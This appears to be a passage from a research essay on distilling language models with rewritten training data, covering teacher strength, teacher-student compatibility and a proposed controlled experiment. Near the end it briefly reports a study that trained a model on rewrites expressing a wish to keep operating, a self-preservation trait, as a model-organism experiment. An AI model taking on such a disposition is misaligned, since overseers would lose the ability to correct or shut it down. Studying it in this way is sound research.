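The results also give some evidence that a stronger teacher helps. Qwen2.5-72B was a better teacher than every smaller Qwen2.5 model for every student except Qwen2.5-3B, and its lead was largest with Llama-3.1-8B, the largest student. The very small Qwen2-1.5B was among the worst teachers for every student, so teachers seem to need some minimum strength. Above that minimum the results are uneven, and the developers may also have tuned the models in a family differently.

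These scores are weak evidence about knowledge, because both benchmarks use a GPT judge. In a separate test with different instructions, GPT-4 was a worse teacher than six open models, averaging 5.7 against their 8.6 to 16.2. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judge rated them lower. If they are right, this test measured differences in length more than in ability.

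In another of their experiments, a single teacher, Gemma-2-9b-it, wrote five answers to each instruction, and a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) picked the best and the worst. Students trained on the best answers scored 1.9 or 2.3 points higher than those trained on the worst, depending on the student. This difference is as large as many of the gaps between teachers of different sizes, but it can't come from one teacher knowing more than another, because the same model wrote all the answers.

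### Whether the teacher suits the student

Xu and colleagues explain the paradox by compatibility. In their analogy, a textbook for college students may be too hard for children in primary school. They measure it with the compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR), which can rank teachers before anyone trains a student:

$$\mathrm{CAR}(D,\theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta \, L(D,\theta)}$$

Here *D* is the set of one teacher's answers, *r* is their average score from a reward model, *L* is the student's average loss on them before training, and θ is the student's weights. Loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity, so a low loss means the answers are familiar to the student. The constant β, which Xu and colleagues set to 3, controls how much unfamiliar answers count against a teacher.

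Suppose a strong teacher's answers have an average reward of 10 and a loss of 0.6, while a weaker teacher's have a reward of 8 and a loss of 0.4. The weaker teacher gets a slightly higher CAR score, 3.64 compared with 3.57. But if both rewards were two points lower, the strong teacher would score higher, 2.86 compared with 2.73. The ranking therefore depends on where the reward scale starts, even though reward models usually learn from comparisons, which makes only the differences between their scores meaningful.

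CAR also adds little to the reward model's predictions. Its ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.889 with how well their students did, compared with 0.871 for the reward score alone and 0.432 for perplexity under the student. Xu and colleagues say that CAR still improves on the reward score when they use a weaker reward model, but the correlations they report average 0.798 for CAR and 0.804 for the reward score alone. Compatibility may well matter, but CAR's results are poor evidence that it does.

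Results with related teachers are more suggestive. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B each learned most from their own tuned versions, ahead of much larger models. But Qwen2-1.5B's own tuned version was its second-worst teacher of the 19 in the main comparison.

Later studies also find that the best teacher depends on the student. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) reports a substantial improvement when a Gemma 3 student learned from a Gemma 3 teacher, and attributes it partly to their shared tokenizer. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) uses a small model to choose a teacher for each prompt. Smaller teachers often suited small students better, although the method sent many prompts to Qwen2.5-72B regardless of the student. Models that write long chains of thought were rarely the best choice for small students, but some complex prompts needed them.

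*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) has the teacher and student write each answer together. Students trained on these mixed answers did better than students trained on answers the teacher wrote alone. The gain was only 1.07% when Qwen3-235B taught Qwen3-8B, but it was larger with teachers from other model families, as expected if compatibility matters. However, the mixed answers were sometimes also better than the teacher's. On a coding benchmark with a 40,000-token limit, solutions written jointly by GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B scored 10.99% higher than those GPT-OSS-120B wrote alone, perhaps because the student's contributions shortened the reasoning.

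The paradox also appears with much stronger models. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), Kimi-K3 had the highest CL-bench score of the teachers, 27.0, but its student scored only 19.7. Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 23.9, and its student scored 22.8. Both students scored well above the untuned model's 13.7. After further training with reinforcement learning, the students of different teachers reached similar scores on this test.

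### Hard tasks where strength pays

On some difficult tasks, a stronger teacher produces clearly better training data. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) trained a model to write proofs that computer code behaves as intended, using the same procedure with two teachers. With up to 100 attempts per problem, the student solved 39% of the test problems after training on data from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15% after training on data from the lighter o4-mini. With up to 600 attempts and a chance to debug, the scores were 49% and 22%.

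*ChartVerse* (2026) found a similar advantage for questions about charts. An 8B student trained on 100,000 examples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher did better than one trained on 600,000 examples from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The paper describes the 100,000 as a high-quality subset, so how they were selected may explain some of the difference.

Transferred knowledge is a plausible explanation in both cases, especially for the proofs. A proof is scored on whether it works, so a better layout can't raise the score directly. But the stronger teacher may also have written more complete and reliable examples, and neither test shows how often the student could have produced the same steps with enough attempts. Both tests also used a teacher to create solutions, which requires much more than rearranging existing ones.

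### The larger sweeps on pretraining text

DatologyAI, which sells data curation, ran more systematic tests on web text rewritten for pretraining. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), it used Llama 3 models of three sizes to rewrite 10 billion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on each rewritten set, mixed half-and-half with the original text. Average accuracy over 14 benchmarks was 47.3% with the 1B rewriter, 48.8% with the 3B and 49.2% with the 8B, compared with 45.5% from training on the original text twice.

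The rewriter's general ability was also a poor predictor of the quality of its data. Among four rewriters with 7 to 14 billion parameters, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score (59.6%) but produced the best student (49.9%). Phi-4 had the highest (66.6%), and its student scored 49.5%. The order may be chance, since there were only four rewriters and the students' scores differed by a point or less, but there is no sign that ability beyond a certain level helped.

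Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested a much wider range of model sizes. Gemma 3 models turned web pages into maths word problems with worked solutions, and student models trained on a mix of these problems and ordinary web text. The table gives the student models' average scores on 12 benchmarks.

| Rewriter size | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
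|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

The 270-million-parameter rewriter was too weak for every student, and the 27B rewriter never did better than the 1B. The two largest students did best with the 12B rewriter, but its lead over the 1B was under half a point. Repeated training runs in the same study varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so most of the differences among rewriters of 1B and larger are too small to interpret.

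The rewriter size at which gains stop depends on the task and the model family. With a more complex prompt that asks the rewriter to plan before it writes, data from the 4B Gemma model trained a better student than data from the 1B model (14.58 against 13.72). In the SmolLM2 family, scores were still rising at the largest available size, from 12.69 with the 135M model to 14.45 with the 360M and 15.88 with the 1.7B.

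The choice of model family affected scores more than most changes in model size did. Data from SmolLM2 1.7B gave an average score of 16.55 across four formats, compared with 14.49 for data from Qwen 3 1.7B. Niklaus and colleagues point out that SmolLM2's developers had trained it on rewriting tasks. Its outputs were also more varied. In a sample of 10,000, more than three-quarters of Qwen 3's outputs began identically, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

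These results fit the prediction for form much better than the one for knowledge. They don't rule out transferred knowledge, because even a 1B rewriter has seen far more text than these students, which trained on only about 20 billion tokens. Another DatologyAI experiment addresses this more directly. When Llama-3.1-8B continued web documents in their original style, it could draw freely on its own knowledge, but its text raised the student's score by only 0.7 points over repeating the originals. When the same model rephrased documents into a new form, which needed less new content, the gain was 3.7 points. However, the two tests didn't use exactly the same source text, and continuations may contain little useful information.

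Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used Llama-3.1-8B either to rephrase web pages for a 300-million-parameter student or to add explanations linking one part of a page to the next. Rephrasing helped the student as much as having 1.48 times the original data, and adding explanations helped as much as having 1.80 times. Kim and colleagues are more concerned that the stronger model's knowledge contributed to the gain from explanations than to the gain from rephrasing, so the larger gain is weaker evidence about the effect of format.

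*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) largely removes differences in the rewriters' training data. It pretrained rewriters with 550 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the same limited set of documents, then trained them to rewrite using 4,000 examples from a stronger model. With a small amount of rewritten text in the mixture, a student did slightly better with the smallest rewriter than with the largest, by 0.011 bits per byte of text, but with much more rewritten text it did better with the largest, by 0.069. In this case, a larger rewriter helped even though it hadn't been pretrained on more documents than the smaller one. If students also improve with rewriter size on other data, the cause could again be the rewriter's size rather than additional training data.

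### From web pages to training answers

Instruction data may need a stronger rewriter than web pages do. The pretraining sweeps kept a large share of original text in the mixture, but a rewritten instruction dataset often contains no original answers. If rewriter size matters most when rewritten text dominates, a small rewriter that is good enough for web pages may noticeably harm instruction data.

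Errors probably also do more harm in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Only 68% of SmolLM2's maths outputs had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen 3's, yet SmolLM2's data produced the better pretrained model. In pretraining, the student model trains on billions of other tokens and also learns from unfinished text. Fine-tuning on a few thousand short answers teaches it how to answer, so it might learn to stop halfway through a solution.

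The rewriter also has to be good enough at the subject to restate it correctly. Mistral-7B's restatements of human-written algebra solutions reached the wrong result about three-quarters of the time, and Llama-2-13B-chat couldn't restate maths solutions at all. Both models are much larger than the 1B model that was sufficient for web pages, although they are also older. On material this hard, scores could keep rising as the rewriter grows well beyond 1B, simply because more of the answers stay correct.

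*Ladders of Thought* (2026) offers some evidence that a stronger rewriter produces better fine-tuning data. It used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters to rewrite the questions in a dataset into progressively simpler ones. In one version of the experiment, the same teacher, GPT-5-mini, wrote all the answers, so only the rewriter changed. The paper concludes that the choice of rewriter affects the student more than the choice of teacher does, because a weak rewriter changes the meaning of some questions and a strong teacher can't repair that. A stronger rewriter seems to help here mainly by preserving the original questions' meaning, though rewriting questions is a different task from reformatting answers.

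## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Comparing rewriters of different sizes changes several things at once. A more informative experiment would independently vary which model rewrites the answers and how much it may change them. The rewriter would be either the student or a stronger model, and the prompt would either restrict it to changes of form or let it improve the answer freely. These four combinations, plus the original answers as a baseline, give five training sets, each used to train a separate copy of the student.

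Both rewriters should see the question and the old answer under both prompts, form-only and free. The form-only prompt instructs the rewriter to keep every claim, quantity and step, and to change only layout, order and wording. The free prompt also lets it add, remove and correct material. Many published studies instead compare rewriting with answering from scratch, which changes both what the model may write and whether it sees the old answer.

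Suppose the student scores 40 after training on the original answers. The other four scores, also invented, are these:

| Who rewrites | Form only | Free |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 46 | 47 |
| A stronger model | 48 | 55 |

Let $O$ be the score with the original answers, $S$ a score with the student's rewrites, and $T$ a score with the stronger model's rewrites. Each comparison is then a difference between two of these scores.

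| Comparison | Difference | Invented value | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting by the student | $S_{\text{form}} - O$ | 6 | Layout, familiar wording, or less damage to existing skills |
| The student's additions | $S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{form}}$ | 1 | Elaboration |
| Stronger rewriter, form only | $T_{\text{form}} - S_{\text{form}}$ | 2 | Fewer mistakes, better form, or content that slipped in |
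| Stronger rewriter, free | $T_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{free}}$ | 8 | Transferred knowledge, better elaboration, fewer mistakes or better form |
| The stronger model's additions | $T_{\text{free}} - T_{\text{form}}$ | 7 | Elaboration or transferred knowledge |

Even the 8 points in the fourth row could overstate the effect of the stronger model's knowledge, because that model may have chosen more helpful explanations that the student could also have written.

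### Why no single percentage split exists

Free rewriting by the stronger model gains 15 points over the original answers. Letting the student change only the form of the answers accounts for the first 6 points. If we then replace the student with the stronger model, the score rises by 2, and lifting the form-only restriction adds another 7. If we instead lift the restriction first, the score rises by 1, and replacing the student adds 8. The stronger model's share of the gain is therefore 2 points out of 15 (13%) or 8 out of 15 (53%), depending only on the order of the steps.

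The 6 points between those two figures are the interaction:

$$(T_{\text{free}} - T_{\text{form}}) - (S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{form}}) = 7 - 1 = 6$$

These points appear only when the rewriter is both stronger and free to add material, so they can't be attributed to either factor alone. Averaging the two orders would attribute 5 points to the stronger model, although no actual change to the training data in this example has an effect of that size.

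It would be better to report all five scores, the effect of the stronger rewriter under each permission, and the interaction with its margin of error. That margin will be wide because the interaction combines four scores. On a 1,300-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is about 2.8 points, so a 6-point interaction has a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 11.4 points. Testing every student on the same questions should narrow the range, while variation between training runs will widen it.

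The order of the steps can matter in real data too. In the GSM8K results that Ren, Wu and Liu published in 2024, using GPT-4 instead of Mistral-7B as the writer lowered Mistral's score by 3.9 points when the writer restated human solutions, but raised it by 10.6 points when the writer answered from scratch. Human solutions filled the gaps in Mistral's own set of from-scratch answers. With Claude 3.5 as the writer, the score rose by 10.4 points for restatements and 9.5 points for answers from scratch, so the order hardly mattered. Answers from scratch are only a rough substitute for free rewriting, but the difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 suggests that a split found with one stronger model may not hold for another.

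### The reverse cell

When the stronger model rewrites freely, it adds its content and its style to the data together. Another training set, called the reverse cell, keeps the stronger model's content but rewrites it in the style of the student or of the original answers. In the invented example, a score of 54 in the reverse cell would mean that the stronger model's style hardly mattered. A score of 48 would be ambiguous, because the restyling could have removed useful content as well as the style.

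Ren, Wu and Liu made an original-style version by having GPT-4 add detail to human solutions in the human style. Restyling is harder for reasoning models, whose answers include thousands of tokens of working. Researchers tried several methods in 2026.

The simplest way to restyle a teacher's text is to prompt the student model to rewrite it. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) did this in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* to teach two models to consider how a name in a question might be written in another script. Gemini wrote questions with suitable reasoning. Each model then rewrote that reasoning in its own voice, using the start of its own reasoning on the same question as a guide. The prompt told it to keep the logic and the final answer. Bandarkar and colleagues didn't train a model on Gemini's original wording, so we can't tell whether restyling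 contributed to their modest gains.

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* has the teacher write the problem-solving in each answer, while the student writes the final answer and connecting phrases such as "okay, let's see". One model writes up to 20 tokens, and a small classifier finds where the text switches between problem-solving and connecting phrases. The method discards the text after that point, and the other model continues from there.

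The same paper shows how much the method of restyling matters. Its student, Qwen3-8B, scored 18.75 on OJBench, a programming benchmark, before training and 8.73 after training on answers by GPT-OSS-120B. It scored 25.43 after training on the jointly written answers, but only 14.22 when it wrote its own reasoning and answers with the teacher's answers as a reference. Both methods put the teacher's content into the student's words, but only the first improved on the original score. A student that has already seen the answer may take shortcuts in its reasoning, which would make that reasoning a poor example to learn from.

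The researchers also prompted the teacher to imitate the student. To human readers, the teacher's final answers looked very similar to the student's, but training on them still severely damaged the student's performance, perhaps because prompting does little to change the style of the long reasoning.

*TraceForge* replaces a teacher's reasoning with the output of a generator trained on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, a model in the student's family. A second model, the critic, learns to distinguish real reasoning from generated reasoning, and its feedback trains the generator to produce more realistic reasoning. The student did better on two coding benchmarks with the generated reasoning than with the teacher's. However, the generator doesn't have access to the teacher's reasoning, so any method that appears only there is lost. The generator may also pass on knowledge from Qwen3.8-Max,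 which is much stronger than the student.

Restyling can also remove the knowledge the experiment is meant to measure. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) warns that choosing reasoning steps to which the student assigns high probability discards the teacher's most valuable ones, such as an unexpected way to break down a problem. A restyling method that only minimises perplexity would have the same flaw.

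The paper's method for choosing a teacher could also be a safer way to check style. Each teacher explains in its own words what the problem asks for, and the researchers measure how well the student predicts the first 100 tokens. Because the problem is the same for every teacher, differences in the student's predictions should mostly reflect wording. The same test could show whether restyling has made text more familiar to the student.

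### Controls

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Check a sample of answers for added, dropped and corrected claims | Counting new content as form |
| Match the length of the answers, and add a training set with filler text | Crediting content or layout with an effect of length |
| Use the same surviving questions in every training set | Mistaking an easier or larger set for a better rewrite |
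| Apply the same correctness filter to every set | Crediting a rewriter with the benefit of the filter |
| Use the same training method for every set | Crediting the text with an effect of the method |
| Repeat each run with several random seeds | Treating chance variation as an effect |
| Train both a base student and a chat-tuned one | Mistaking avoided damage for learning |
| Use judges unrelated to the rewriter | Rewarding the student for the rewriter's habits |

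The check for new claims matters most in the form-only sets. A person, or a model unrelated to the rewriter, can compare each new answer with the old one and mark every claim as kept, added, dropped or corrected. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no added claims, then probably fewer than 1% of all answers in the set contain any.

Length is difficult to control because the free prompt is supposed to test elaboration, which adds text. Researchers could train on all the answers at their natural length, and again on only the questions for which all versions are about equally long. The jointly written answers in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* were about 7,600 tokens shorter than the teacher's on average, so length could explain part of their advantage.

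Filler text can have large effects. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on maths answers with the result in a box. The model then boxed its answers to other questions 10.3% of the time. This rate rose to 94.5% when each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, and to 62.5% when it began with a neutral sentence about the question belonging to a larger set of problems. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the neutral sentence's effect. Without that comparison, the whole increase to 94.5% would have seemed to come from what the sentence about boxing said.

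Keeping the same questions in every set can introduce its own bias. *Imprinting* (2026), a study of how teachers influence students' behaviour, kept only questions that all its teacher variants had answered correctly at least once. In a rewriting experiment, such a rule would remove the questions the student can't handle, where a stronger model's knowledge should help most. A second version of the experiment could keep every question and use the original answer in all sets whenever any rewriter failed.

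The correctness filter also removes faithful form-only rewrites of wrong answers, because they keep the error. The main experiment should therefore start from original answers with correct results, and a separate experiment could use answers with known errors to measure the value of correcting them. Researchers should also report how many rewrites passed the filter, since making fewer mistakes is an advantage of a stronger rewriter.

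The training method can matter more than the text. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on a solution chosen by consensus gained 1.4 points. Training the model to match the token probabilities of a teacher that had the same solution in its prompt gained 10.5. Replacing the solution with an empty placeholder left the model almost unchanged, so the training method alone didn't produce the gain.

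A placebo would also be useful for free rewriting. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) uses the same prompt template with the reference solution, a shuffled one, or none. Researchers could likewise give the rewriter an old answer to a different question. If the student learned just as much from the resulting data as from ordinary rewrites, the old answers would have contributed nothing, and the free rewriting would have been regeneration.

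The experiment needs several seeds because a single run can be very unstable. In *TraceForge*, which reports one run for each training set, the student trained on the teacher's own reasoning scored 66% on HumanEval+ early in training, 34% later and 65% at the end. The generated reasoning led by only 3.7 points on that benchmark. Researchers should decide before training which checkpoint to evaluate.

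The experiment should also evaluate all the student models in the same session. De la Fuente and Conmy found a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models on a test of harmful behaviour, but the gap shrank to 0.2 points when they measured both models together. They also had to replace a GPT-4.1 grader that reported about twice as many harmful actions as it should have. Its errors differed between the models, so they wouldn't have cancelled out in a comparison.

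The effect of a teacher's answers can even reverse depending on the type of student. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, training on GPT-OSS-120B's answers improved Qwen3-8B-Base but damaged the reasoning model that Qwen's developers had made from it. An experiment with only one of these students would give a misleading picture of how useful the teacher's answers are.

### Measuring what the student learned

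The best sign of transferred knowledge is a gain on questions that the student could not answer before training. To find such questions, researchers could give the untrained student the best available prompt, sample 200 answers to each open-ended question, and keep the questions it never gets right. Its true success rate on such a question is probably below 1.5%.

On these hard questions, better form might still turn a very rare success into a common one. The most useful comparison is therefore between students trained on the two sets of free rewrites, since both could have learned a better form. If only the student trained on the stronger model's rewrites improves, transferred knowledge becomes a much more likely explanation. Testing for transferred facts also requires questions about the specific claims the rewriter added.

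The experiment should also score the student's outputs in a way that ignores format. A person, or a model given the correct answer, can look for the student's answer anywhere in the output. If a gain appears only with the usual scoring script, it comes from the format.

Researchers should also prompt the untrained student to use the new format. In the invented example, if a prompt alone raised the student's score to 46, the form-only training would have taught it nothing beyond what a prompt can elicit. Students that are base models will probably need worked examples in the prompt, and trying several prompts is worthwhile because a bad one can lower the score.

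The tests should cover old abilities as well as new ones. De la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite the same responses so that they expressed concern for animals or a wish to keep operating. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites instilled these traits more strongly, but training on the student's own rewrites preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Which rewriter looks better therefore depends on which outcome is measured.

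With these measures, each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Format effect | Both form-only sets beat the original answers, and a prompt alone produces much of the gain |
| Elaboration | The student's free rewrites beat its form-only ones, mainly on questions it could sometimes answer before |
| Transferred knowledge | The stronger model's free rewrites beat the student's, including on questions the student never answered before, and the advantage survives restyling |
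| Familiarity | The stronger model's content works better in the student's style, and the best wording differs between students |
| Judge preference | The gain shrinks with unrelated judges and disappears when only correct answers count |

### Which cells published studies cover

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several of these conditions together in *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation*. They trained chat-tuned Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on science, tool-use and medical questions. The students averaged 52.2 when trained on the original answers and 56.4 when trained on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's restatements of those answers. They averaged 8.5 points less when trained on answers the same 7B model wrote from scratch than when trained on its restatements.

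Koh and colleagues conclude that the gain over answering from scratch came from the information in the original answers. That is plausible, and the gain disappeared in medicine, where they think the 7B model already knew the material. But they dropped every generated answer with a wrong result, and a model without the reference answer probably fails more often, so the two sets may have contained different questions. The students' own rewrites averaged 44.1, worse than the original answers, but that score comes from on-policy training, so it doesn't show how well ordinary fine-tuning on the same rewrites would have worked.

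The table shows which parts of the design each study covers. "From scratch" means the writer didn't see an old answer, and "partly" means the prompt or the training method differs from the design.

| Study | Original answers | Student, form only | Student, free | Stronger model, form only | Stronger model, free | Reverse cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren, Wu and Liu | Yes | Yes | From scratch | Yes | From scratch | Original style |
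| *Reformatted Alignment* | Yes | – | – | Partly | Partly | – |
| *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* | Yes | – | – | Partly | From scratch | – |
| Yang, Pang and colleagues | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Koh and colleagues | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | From scratch | – |
| De la Fuente and Conmy | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* | – | – | From scratch | – | From scratch | Student's style |
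| *TraceForge* | – | – | – | – | From scratch | Student's style |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | Student's style |

Ren, Wu and Liu come closest to the full design, but they use only chat-tuned students, and their training sets don't all cover the same questions. De la Fuente and Conmy let both rewriters work freely from the same old answers, but they don't include form-only versions. None of these studies tests all four combinations of rewriter and permission while always showing the rewriter the old answer.

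The full experiment needs seven training sets: the original answers, the four kinds of rewrite, and the stronger model's content in two other styles. Training two students on each set with five seeds would take 70 runs, plus a few more for the filler and placebo tests. If each run used about 1,000 examples, as most of Ren, Wu and Liu's did, checking the rewritten answers would probably take more work than the training.
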